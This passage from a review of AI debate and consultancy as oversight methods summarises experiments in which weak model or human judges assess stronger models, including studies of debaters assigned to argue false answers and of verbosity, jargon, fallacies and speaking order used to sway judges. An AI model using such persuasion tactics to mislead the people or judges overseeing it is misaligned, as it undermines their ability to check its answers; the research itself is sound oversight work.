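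Gemma-3-4B, a small model, initially answered nearly three-quarters of the questions correctly, but after reading a case for each side it did no better than a coin toss. Two equally fluent arguments may have overridden its initial knowledge. The other two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also became less accurate, though not significantly.

Some model judges were assigned a belief, which was true for half of them and false for the rest. These judges had more room to improve, but only two of the five commercial models became significantly more accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 50.3% to 60.1%.

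Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy hardly changed, but debate made judges with a true belief slightly more accurate (91.4% to 93.4%) and judges with a false belief less accurate (13.1% to 8.1%). Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% among judges with a true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% among those with a false one.

A likely explanation is that a debate always contains a case for what the judge has been told to believe, while half of the consultancies contain only the case against it. If so, debate may be a poor way to correct a judge that is looking for support for its belief. Debate did not entrench every model's belief, however. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but even in this best case the judge was still wrong about four times out of five.

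### A critic for programs and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues used tasks in which the judge can see everything it needs to check the answer but may lack the skill to do so. One set had 976 programming problems, where a correct program passes hidden tests. The other had 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

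In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as critic, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic. The table also shows how often the judge did its own checks, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) | 95% interval | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
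|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +6.2 to +25.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +6.1 to +22.7 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | +10.5 to +17.8 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | −0.9 to +3.7 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | −3.4 to +3.1 | 67% | 53% |

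Debate helped three pairs and made no measurable difference to the other two. In those three, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only an answer and no speeches, it rejected many correct solutions. Adding the critic's opening raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33 points.

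Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. One is that the critic must be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than a judge that sees the answer without any speeches. Being better at checking answers than at producing them is not enough, because the debater model had that ability in all five pairs, including those that did not benefit. In the pairs that did not benefit, the Qwen critic was only 0.7 points ahead of the judge and the gpt-oss critic was slightly behind, so neither could help the judge much.

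The other condition is that the judge must check the criticism instead of just summarising it. Elasky and colleagues illustrate this with a problem called "Construct a tree". The program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree of n points, one of them the root, so that the subtree sizes add up to s. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it. The total is smallest when every other point is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has size n and each of the other n − 1 points has a subtree of size 1, for a total of 2n − 1.

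The proposed program rejected a request only if the total s was smaller than the number of points n. It would therefore accept a request for three points with a total of 3, although the smallest possible total is 5. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases and one trivial case, found no problem and accepted the program. The critic stated the correct minimum and gave a case in which the program failed. The judge could then check one small claim instead of solving the whole problem. It derived the minimum again, traced the case with three points, and rejected the program.

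In a debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the critic was also right, but the judge dismissed its objection with high confidence. The program worked when its input n was 1 or more but failed when n was 0, as the critic pointed out. The judge produced a table of checks that included n = 0, but in that row it claimed that the program handled zero separately. The program had no such instruction. When n was 0, its loop would not run at all, and it would print 4.

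These transcripts show that checking can matter, but the scores do not show that it is necessary. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, which a judge could also have achieved by copying the critic's opinion. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge checked far less often once there was a critic, yet its macro-F1 did not fall. The two conditions also failed together in the same two pairs, so these data do not show what would happen if only one failed.

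The distinction matters if the critic might be dishonest. These critics were free to agree with the proposer and did not have to defend an answer they thought was wrong. Copying an honest critic who knows more is a good strategy, but it would fail in a debate with assigned sides, where one debater always argues for the false answer.

The size of the gains also depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to work through an example, and to find a specific failing input before calling an answer wrong. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and related instructions for the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 after consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 after debate, so debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The original prompt had made the judge too ready to reject correct answers when there was no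 critic.

With the simpler prompt and a stronger judge, the lead was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. But simpler instructions made gpt-oss-20B worse in every condition.

For the Qwen pair, 7.3 points is the safer estimate. The gains on the logic puzzles have not been tested in the same way, and they come from only 120 problems. Debate helped both logic pairs but only one of the three programming pairs, so the type of task could also explain part of the split.

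### When both debaters are wrong

Debaters who choose their own answers can both be wrong, which can't happen when they are assigned opposite sides of a claim. If one argued that sharks get cancer as often as people and the other that sharks never get it, the judge should reject both answers.

Elasky and Nakasako tested this situation in experiments they published in February 2026, before the study of five pairs. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program and argued for it, and the judge, the weaker GPT-5-nano, could accept both programs, one or neither. When both programs were wrong, the judge's verdicts were correct 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time when each copy defended its program without answering the other.

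Across all the programming tasks, the judge accepted 30% of wrong programs when it saw no speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave without speeches, and about three-quarters of these changes made the judge less accurate. Consultancy changed only 4.6%.

Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that at least one must be right. In a later paper, Elasky and colleagues give a different explanation, that many of the programs counted as wrong were not wrong. The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks with automated tests, and a review flagged problems in 646 of the tasks.

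The instructions for one task specified a series of dates that included both the start and end dates. From 1 to 10 January, that makes ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten. The judge accepted the programs, but they failed the test.

Faulty tests would also lower the judge's score after consultancy, so they do not by themselves explain why debate did so much worse. They could explain it if debate was better than consultancy at convincing the judge that a program followed the instructions, because the judge would then accept more programs that the tests wrongly rejected. But the figures would be the same if the judge had been misled by two bad programs. Repeating the debates on the corrected tasks would help to separate these explanations. Until then, the 11% figure is a reason for experiments to include cases with no correct side, but not a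 reliable estimate of how often debate misleads a judge in such cases.

The February results were also poor overall. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, about the same in four, and better in one. In nearly every condition, showing the judge only the proposed answers worked at least as well as adding speeches.

Debate's one win over consultancy came on logic puzzles, when the debater model wrote four versions of each speech and the judge saw the highest-scoring one. This raised accuracy with debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Like the 2024 results with more persuasive debaters, this suggests that weak speeches can hide some of the benefit of debate, at least on difficult tasks.

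### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare debate with different baselines. The table shows the same debate results against two baselines. Figures for Elasky and colleagues are in macro-F1 points, and the others are in accuracy points.

| Study and judge | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with no speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, people | +10.1 | +6.9 |
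| Carro and colleagues, people | +8.9 | +16.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.4 | −6.3 |
| Elasky and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +17.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4's results would count as a small success for debate when compared with consultancy, but as a failure when compared with the model's own earlier answers. Both comparisons are valid. The first matters to someone who must rely on an AI system's arguments, and the second to someone who could also ignore them. The mixed results from 2024 were similar, with debate beating consultancy more reliably than it beat direct answering.

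Another option is to accept the stronger model's answer without a judge. In a discussion of their results, Kenton and colleagues defended scoring consultancy by the judge's verdicts because those verdicts would be used as feedback to train the consultant. They agreed that the consultant's own accuracy is a better measure of its performance. For a reader who only wants the right answer, an honest and well-informed model may be more useful without a judge.

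The choice of baseline cannot explain all of the results. Debate beat even open consultancy in three of Elasky and colleagues' pairs. The people in Carro and colleagues' study also improved on their own earlier answers, though most of the models did not.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. This fits the results of the experiments with a hidden text, and of the one on COVID-19 claims, where human judges saw only the speeches while the debaters had web sources. It also fits the results for the commercial models that could already answer about 90% of the questions correctly, since debate could add little.

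The missing information can also be something the judge overlooked, rather than a hidden document. In the tree problem, the judge could have worked out the minimum from the instructions but did not consider it until the critic mentioned it. But debate does not always help a judge that lacks information. Gemma-3-4B was initially wrong on more than a quarter of the claims, so it had room to improve, yet the debates made it worse.

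A judge must therefore also be able to use the debaters' arguments. Carro and colleagues point out that in their results, as in those of Kenton and colleagues, debate seemed to work best when the judge was somewhat weaker than the debaters. It could do harm when the judge was much weaker or nearly as strong. GPT-5.2 did better with debate, while the small models did worse. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in strength to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, to benefit.

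This pattern is less convincing across all the studies. Human judges improved even though they presumably had the largest gap in knowledge. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate still beat consultancy when GPT-4o judged debates between copies of itself. Among Elasky and colleagues' programming pairs, only the pair with the smallest gap in problem-solving ability benefited.

General ability therefore seems too crude a measure. The critic's advantage in recognising wrong answers, which Elasky and colleagues measured directly, sorts their five pairs correctly. Researchers can also measure it on a small set of solved problems before running any debates. However, Elasky and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing results from only five pairs, and they say it does not apply neatly to debates with assigned sides. A critic that must attack the true answer half of the time is not always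 giving its honest opinion, so its skill at recognising wrong answers may not help the judge.

Debate improved people's verdicts more than it improved those of most models, but the models were usually more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by six points with debate, but it was still right on 79.0% of the claims, compared with 57.6% for people who had read a debate. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 92.9% without reading a debate.

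These figures do not show that models judge arguments better than people, because much of the models' accuracy probably came from training. A fair comparison would need factual claims that neither the people nor the models knew, such as findings published after the models' training ended, so that both groups would start near 50% accuracy.

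## What the judge can check: evidence and sources in debate-based fact-checking

In most of the debates described so far, the judge could not look anything up and had to rely on the debaters for any facts it lacked. Some fact-checking systems combine debate with a document search and show the judge the documents it finds, which makes it harder for a debater to invent a source. The search also makes the results harder to interpret, because the documents could improve the verdicts even without a debate.

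### One set of documents for both debaters

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DebateCV, a system that starts with a claim and a set of web documents from an earlier search. One debater argues that the claim is true and the other that it is false, and both must cite the documents. The judge, called the moderator in the paper, has the same documents, so it can check a quotation against its source.

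After each round, the moderator summarises the new points and notes what evidence is missing. It ends the debate when the two sides start repeating themselves, or after three rounds at the latest. It then writes a justification and chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence, which also covers claims that are true but misleading.

One of the paper's examples is a false claim that New Zealand's Abortion Act does not require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. Lawmakers had rejected amendments to add such a duty, and two systems that don't use debate concluded that the claim was true. In the debate, the side arguing against the claim pointed to a passage the other systems had overlooked, which showed that the Act already contains the duty and the amendments were redundant.

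The debaters argued well without special training, but the moderator judged badly. The system was tested on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. The small model Llama-3.1-8B gave correct verdicts on 53.8% of the claims as an untrained moderator, compared with 62.4% when it read the documents without a debate. The moderator often answered "not enough evidence" when the evidence was sufficient. The paper suggests that this may be because the answer avoids contradicting either debater.

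To train a moderator, the team needed debates with known answers. No such collection existed, so they ran the untrained system on 3,068 other AVeriTeC claims, and it got 936 wrong. For each mistake, they gave GPT-4o the transcript and the correct verdict, and it wrote a justification for that verdict based on the debate. The team then trained the moderator to produce the correct verdict and its justification from the transcript. Training only on the corrected mistakes gave 70.8% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for training only on the debates that the moderator had already judged correctly.

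The table shows accuracy when Llama-3.1-8B gives the verdict. HerO is a single model trained on the same 3,068 claims. The two search methods that supplied the documents are also called HerO and InFact.

| | Evidence collected by people | Documents from HerO's search | Documents from InFact's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, untrained | 76.8% | 62.4% | 65.0% |
| One model, trained (HerO) | 80.4% | 70.2% | 67.8% |
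| Debate, untrained moderator | 66.6% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| Debate, trained moderator | 83.4% | 72.8% | 73.6% |

Debate beat HerO by 2.6 to 5.8 points, but HerO was not always the strongest non-debate system. GPT-4o reached 68.8% with InFact's documents, and a vote among three copies of GPT-4o reached 81.8% with the human evidence. Against the best competitor in each column, debate's lead was 1.6 to 4.8 points.

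Better retrieval cannot explain this gain, because both systems read the same documents. Stronger debaters cannot explain it either, since accuracy hardly changed (72.6%) when the debaters ran on Llama-3.1-8B instead of GPT-4o-mini. It is harder to rule out the GPT-4o justifications included in the moderator's training, because no experiment trained a single model on similar justifications without a debate.

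The evidence affected accuracy more than the debate did. Replacing HerO's search results with the evidence human fact-checkers had found raised accuracy by about ten points, with or without debate. He and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts a correct verdict only if the retrieved evidence is similar enough to the fact-checkers' evidence. DebateCV's accuracy falls from 72.8% to 54.4% on this score, so about a quarter of its correct verdicts relied on evidence that wasn't similar enough.

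Better search may therefore improve the verdicts with less computation. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reports 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC without debate, using live web search and a model with only 4 billion parameters. This result is not directly comparable with DebateCV's, because a live search can find pages missing from DebateCV's fixed collection, possibly including published fact-checks of the same claims.

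DebateCV's justifications may be a clearer advantage. He and colleagues asked 36 people with postgraduate training in journalism or communications to compare them with HerO's. The raters gave DebateCV 3.67 out of 5 for clarity about the evidence and HerO 2.60. But they saw only claims that both systems had judged correctly, so the ratings do not show whether DebateCV's wrong verdicts come with equally convincing reasons.

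### A different search tool for each debater

If both debaters read the same documents, neither can supply a fact that the search missed. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives each debater its own search tool. One tool searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. Each search returns three documents.

The debaters have no assigned sides. Each reads its documents and says whether the claim is supported, refuted or undecided for lack of information. In later rounds, each sees the other's last answer, may rewrite its search query, and answers again. They are told to aim for consensus, so the setup is closer to Du and colleagues' debate towards agreement than to a contest before a judge.

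For example, one claim was about how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott had batted in. The first searches found only single-season figures, so the system could not decide. A new query for the career total found the number, 1,860, which settled the claim.

In every round, the system scores each answer for faithfulness and relevance. Faithfulness is the share of the answer's factual statements that its documents support. If an answer makes four statements and the documents support three, its faithfulness is 0.75. To score relevance, a model writes questions that the answer could be a reply to, and a program measures how similar they are to the original question. The debate ends early if the debaters agree and their answers pass the thresholds of 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. Otherwise, after three rounds, a judge receives the claim, the debate, the retrieved documents and each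 debater's average scores, and gives the verdict.

A high faithfulness score does not mean that an answer is true, because the documents may be wrong or refer to a different date. In one case, a web search found that a police chief had recently died, which contradicted a claim that was true when it was labelled, so an answer could match the documents perfectly and still count as wrong. The scores are still useful. Correct answers had higher average scores than incorrect ones on all four of the paper's fact-checking datasets, and using the scores to control the debate raised accuracy on each, by up to 4.5 points.

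With GPT-4o-mini in all roles, Tool-MAD averaged 71.0% over 200 claims from each of the four datasets. The strongest system without debate, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, averaged 66.1%. Most of the 4.9-point difference came from AVeriTeC, where Tool-MAD scored 62.0% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.0%. On the other three datasets, Tool-MAD led by between half a point and four points.

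DeepSeek-R1 had no search tools in the comparison, so its result does not show what debate added. Jeong and colleagues provide a better test by changing the tools while keeping the debate procedure the same.

| Debaters' tools | AVeriTeC | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can search | 45.0% | 51.8% |
| One searches Wikipedia, the other cannot search | 58.0% | 61.1% |
| Both search Wikipedia | 56.5% | 63.3% |
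| Both search the web | 55.5% | 62.9% |
| One searches Wikipedia, the other the web | 62.0% | 71.0% |

Giving both debaters the same tool added about 11 points, and giving them different tools added about eight more. Rewriting the queries during the debate added at most 2.5 points and made no difference on one dataset.

GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 47.0%, so debate without documents added about five points. Retrieval therefore accounted for most of Tool-MAD's gain. The last eight points could come from the debate, if the debaters corrected each other's mistakes, or from access to both sources.

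Testing a single model with both tools would show which explanation is right, but Jeong and colleagues did not do this. Their single model could search only Wikipedia and averaged 44.0%, worse than GPT-4o-mini without search. They attribute the low score to irrelevant or incomplete documents. But debaters with the same source did much better, so the single model may have used search poorly, in which case its score understates what search can do without debate.

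### A courtroom, and a switch of sides

*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate system, PROClaim. It first splits the claim into premises and searches abstracts of COVID-19 research for each one. It also searches for evidence that favours each side. A model scores every document from 0 to 1 for relevance and for credibility, and the system multiplies the two scores. It admits documents with a combined score above 0.5, marks those between 0.1 and 0.5 as disputed, and drops the rest. A very relevant abstract (0.9) from a doubtful source (0.5) would score 0.45 and count as disputed.

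GPT-5-mini argues for the claim and DeepSeek-V3.2 argues against it. In each round, both debaters name evidence they still need, a model acting as the court refines their search queries, and the system adds new documents unless they closely resemble those it already has. The debaters may also call an expert witness, another model with a suitable persona. This testimony is weaker evidence than a document because the judge cannot trace it to a source.

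The debate can last up to ten rounds but usually stops much earlier. Half of the debates stopped because the debaters' ratings of their own performance had levelled off, and another 41% stopped because the court model decided that both sides had presented enough. Three judges, each a different model, then receive the arguments, the evidence, the testimony and various scores. Each judge finds the claim supported, not supported or inconclusive, and the majority decides.

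Before the judges vote, the two debaters switch sides and repeat the whole debate. This role switch differs from a position swap, which changes the order of the sides but not who argues for them. The role switch is meant to show whether a debater's arguments depend on the evidence or only on its assigned side. Another model compares what each debater said in the two debates and rates the debater's consistency out of ten.

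One of the paper's examples is the false claim that heart muscle damage is not associated with COVID-19 in hospital patients. GPT-5-mini first defended this claim by arguing that high levels of troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, were a general sign of severe illness and that patients without COVID-19 had similar rates of heart injury. After switching sides, it argued that troponin was a direct marker of heart damage and that autopsies had proved the link. The rating model still gave it nine out of ten for consistency, on the grounds that it had only emphasised different parts of the evidence.

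This high score is hard to interpret. Chowdhury and colleagues take it as a sign that the debaters use evidence rather than repeat their first position. But elsewhere in the paper, they cite the same example as a weakness of single models, which can argue for opposite conclusions depending on their instructions. The second reading seems more convincing. A skilled advocate can defend either side without contradicting itself outright, so the score measures skill in advocacy at least as much as respect for the evidence, and a judge can't use it to tell which side is right.

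Chowdhury and colleagues tested PROClaim on 120 claims from Check-COVID, the collection that Rahman and colleagues also used. The table shows how many verdicts were correct.

| System | Correct, of 120 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with document search, no debate | 103 | 85.8% |
| PROClaim | 98 | 81.7% |
| PROClaim without self-assessment by the debaters | 97 | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with document search, no debate | 96 | 80.0% |
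| PROClaim with one judge | 94 | 78.3% |
| PROClaim without the role switch | 93 | 77.5% |
| PROClaim without new searches during the debate | 89 | 74.2% |
| Ordinary debate with document search | 86 | 71.7% |

PROClaim beat ordinary debate by ten points, but GPT-5-mini beat both with one call and no opponent. Its lead over PROClaim was only five claims, which could be luck, but the experiment gives no sign that the debate improved on a good model with a search tool. PROClaim also used about 211,000 tokens (word fragments) per claim. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a single answer leaves no record of how the evidence held up under challenge. Such a record may matter to someone reviewing the verdict, but it does not make the verdict more accurate.

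New searches seem to have contributed most to accuracy. Without them, accuracy fell by 7.5 points, even though the judges agreed with one another more often. That version also limited each debate to three rounds, so the missing documents may not explain the whole drop. Without the role switch, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but the debaters also lost a second chance to search, and the average number of documents fell from 67.5 to 54. Having fewer documents could explain the loss even if testing consistency had no benefit.

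All of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Chowdhury and colleagues ran the full system three times and got 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%. The 81.7% in the table comes from a majority vote over the three runs. A drop of five or nine claims after removing a component could therefore be chance, and only repeated runs of each version would show whether it is.

PROClaim also counts an inconclusive verdict as "supported", because it puts the burden of proof on the side attacking the claim. This rule affects the score because one of the judges often returned "inconclusive" on true claims. The rule would also be risky for public health advice, since a claim could pass as supported just because the evidence was too thin to refute it.

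### Search without debate, on the day's news

The claims in these three experiments came from existing datasets, so fact-checkers or researchers had already settled them. Professional fact-checkers often have to decide within hours, when there is little evidence and nobody has published an answer. In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) tested RealTiCheck, a system without debaters, under those conditions. It searches the web for news about a claim, uses language models to assess what it finds, and combines the results into a verdict.

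On existing datasets, RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. Much of that score depended on which documents were used. Restricting the evidence to mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, keeping only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%.

Arya and colleagues then hired seven professional fact-checkers to assess 174 claims that were less than a day old. They compared the system's verdicts with the fact-checkers', using different thresholds for the share of evidence that had to support a claim. A claim supported by three of eight articles (37.5%) would pass a 25% threshold but not a 75% one. At the 75% threshold, fact-checkers agreed with 88% of the system's "supported" verdicts. The 25% threshold gave a better balance between wrongly accepting claims and missing true ones, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims. On claims where the fact-checkers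 were unanimous, F1 was 0.87.

An editor can therefore choose a strict threshold for routine work and a looser one when missing a true claim would be especially harmful. Debate systems that return only a verdict do not give editors this choice. A verdict that agrees with fact-checkers on the first day may still be wrong, since later evidence may overturn both. No study has run RealTiCheck and a debate system on the same claims, so its results do not rule out that debate would help. But they show that search alone is a strong baseline, which a debate system should have to beat on new claims as well as old ones.

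### When a little checking makes verdicts worse

A judge who cannot read all the sources might still check a few of the debaters' assertions. Surprisingly, in one series of experiments, such checks hindered the judge. According to the project's page on Manifund, a website for funding research, the original design had debaters argue about fictional worlds, so no judge could know the answers from training. The debaters could read a page-long description of each world. The judge could not, but it could ask a limited number of questions about whether the text supported an assertion. An "oracle", a model with access to the description, answered them.

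Judges chose the false side more often with a few questions to the oracle than with none. The project description identifies two common patterns. In one, the judge asked about a true or nearly true assertion by the honest debater, and the oracle indicated that it was false. In the other, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed it, and the judge wrongly concluded that this debater had the better case.

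The second problem could arise in the shark debate, where the debater arguing for the false claim cites a real experiment on tumour cells. If the judge confirms only that the experiment is real, the debater who is wrong about sharks will look more trustworthy.

Confirming one assertion should not change a judge's mind much. Suppose an honest debater makes five true assertions, while a dishonest one makes four true assertions and one false one. A judge who thinks a debater is equally likely to be honest or dishonest checks one assertion at random. The check will confirm an honest debater's assertion every time and a dishonest debater's four times out of five. After a confirmation, the probability that the debater is honest rises from 50% to only 1 / (1 + 0.8), or about 56%. A judge who treats that confirmation as proof may abandon a sounder conclusion drawn from the arguments. Checking all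 five assertions would have exposed the false one.

In an ordinary debate about a factual claim, nothing guarantees that the judge will check the assertion that matters. The prime-number debate avoids this problem because the challenges lead the judge to the one statement that decides the dispute, that 15 is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes in theory how many times a judge must query a debate transcript.

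Later experiments found a smaller effect than the first. Maiorino's *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes* identifies two faults in the original program. The program had turned every "not addressed" answer into "no", so any assertion the text did not mention looked false. Nearly all of the judge's questions had also reached the oracle garbled. The table shows how much a few questions raised the judges' error rate at each stage.

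| Experiment | Questions allowed | Increase in errors (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debates, faulty oracle | A few | 7.2 | 4.6 to 10.2 |
| Same debates, faults corrected | A few | 3.4 | 1.3 to 5.9 |
| New debates | Two | 3.9 | 2.2 to 5.7 |
| Those new debates, judged again by two models | One | 3.8 | 1.8 to 5.8 |
| New worlds, seven mostly strong judges | One | 0.77 | 0.43 to 1.10 |

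In the third experiment, Maiorino planned to run each judgment twice, swapping the positions of the two answers, but the program showed the correct answer in the same position both times. After a statistical adjustment for this error, the estimate was 4.6 points.

False or irrelevant answers from the oracle explain only part of the harm. In the corrected version of the original experiment, extra turns with no information raised errors by 1.6 points. In follow-up tests, Maiorino gave judges the same questions and answers in a neutral table in a fresh conversation, and much of the harm disappeared. Asking questions may therefore affect the judge, for example by committing it to the point it chose to ask about. If so, one model could do the checking and give the results to another that decides.

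The last experiment used 1,070 questions and much newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 as judges. The judges' error rate rose from 4.34% with no questions to the oracle to 5.11% with one, then fell to 4.29% with six. Even this small rise is uncertain. A filter was meant to block questions that asked the oracle for the answer, but about one in ten of the questions it let through broke or may have broken this rule. If such questions had reversed the verdict in just 0.25% of sessions, the effect could disappear. Most of the errors came from one weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was wrong 21% of the time with no questions to the oracle.

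The same experiment also tested judges who could read the full description of the world. They were wrong on 0.59% of the questions when they had only the description, and on 2.41%, about four times as often, when they also had the debate. The debate was deliberately uneven, with Claude Fable 5.1 arguing the false side against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5.5, so an equal match might have misled the judges less.

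## How style, length and speaking order move the verdict

A debater can win because it has better evidence or because it presents its evidence more persuasively. In Maiorino's last experiment, a stronger model argued the false side against a weaker one, so either advantage could have misled the judges. To measure the effect of presentation alone, an experimenter can keep the evidence fixed, rewrite one side's speeches in a different style, and check whether the verdicts change.

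The new style has to go to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested typed decision models, which are cheap judges that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The judges compared two answers to a question, one of them better, and tended to avoid an answer that contained an invented citation. The median judge's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was in the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was in the better one. Testing only the first placement would have made fake citations appear to improve judgment.

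### Sixty-eight detective debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, placed each style on both sides in debates that people judged. The debates were about four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. In "The Diamond Necklace", the culprit is a guest whose pointed heels left dents in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel whose baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide the necklace.

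Each side gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- Anchoring changed where information appeared, because people tend to give too much weight to what they hear first.
- Verbosity made the speeches longer and added another supporting reason.
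- Jargon restated ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
- Fallacies replaced sound reasoning with errors such as a false dilemma, which presents two options as the only ones.

Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 debates with an intervention, because each of the four interventions appeared on either side in two versions. This made 68 debates in total. The analysis covered 369 people, who each read one debate, chose a culprit and earned a small bonus if they were right.

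The side that spoke first won 66.9% of the verdicts when its own speeches were manipulated and 49.7% when its opponent's were. The estimated shift towards the manipulated side is half of this 17.2-point gap, or 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). By type of manipulation, the estimated shift was 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. Only about 75 people saw each type, so none of these four estimates was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

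Readers of the plain debates chose the first speaker's side 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when that side had the manipulated speeches. Compared with plain debates, manipulation raised the second speaker's share by about 21 points but did not help the first speaker. Only 72 people read plain debates, so this pattern may be due to chance. The 8.6 points are an average over both sides, so they don't mean that either side would gain that much by switching from plain speeches to manipulated ones.

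Six model judges read each manipulated debate, and Liu and colleagues kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. So an ordinary wordy speech would probably have less effect than these debates did. A debater trained to win might have a larger effect than these debates did, because training also selects for whatever sways the judge.

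Two other features of the design limit what the study can show about style. A judge could reasonably give some weight to the extra reason in the verbose speeches, so that intervention changed more than presentation. The opponent's speeches also stayed the same throughout, so the opponent never pointed out a false dilemma or put the jargon into plain words, as it could in a real debate.

People were poor at noticing the manipulation. About 55% reported bias in the manipulated debates, but so did 49% of those who read plain ones. The 30% who correctly named the manipulated side chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%). However, they named it after giving their verdict, and people may be readier to see bias in a side they have just rejected. Neither experience of judging debates nor familiarity with the technique reliably protected people. People who rated their confidence at 6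 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

Overall, about 52% of the verdicts were right, and those in the plain debates were no more accurate. The judges were therefore close to guessing even without the manipulations, perhaps because the innocent suspects looked so guilty. People who are unsure may be easier to sway, so the verdicts might shift by a different amount where the evidence clearly favours one side.

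### Who speaks first

In the same study, people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% versus 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker.

The stories themselves could also explain the gap, because the order of the two sides never changed within a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in "Our Quarterback Is Missing" and "The Diamond Necklace" and second in the other two. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair of stories and 51% and 29% in the second, but the first pair may just have been easier. On the plain debates, the six model judges gave 5 correct verdicts out of 12 in the first pair and 8 out of 12 in the second, which is weak evidence that the first pair was not easier. But that pattern could also arise if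 models favour the second speaker. Running every story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from that of the story.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that a model judge can favour the second speaker. Four models debated 145 moral and opinion questions in alternating speeches, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each pair of models held 290 debates, so a judge with no preference would choose the second debater about 145 times. The second debater would win 162 or more by chance in only about one experiment in forty. In five of the six pairs, the second debater won far more often than chance would explain.

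The second debater has the last word, so its case may really be stronger, and the judge's preference for it is not necessarily an error. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment cannot show whether this preference made verdicts less accurate.

In debates where models try to reach agreement without a judge, the first speaker seems to have the advantage. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that when a strong model was grouped with two weaker ones, it had more influence on the majority answer if it spoke first rather than last, and the group was more accurate. The direction of an order effect therefore depends on the debate procedure, so researchers have to measure it for the procedure they use.

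The order of two finished answers now affects a language model's verdict much less than it used to. For the five language models from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same prompt. For two judges from 2024, the figures were 37 and 21. All eight typed decision models still had a clear order bias, although they were told to ignore the order. These tests used separate answers rather than debates, so they did not measure the benefit of having the last word.

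### Formatting, length and tone

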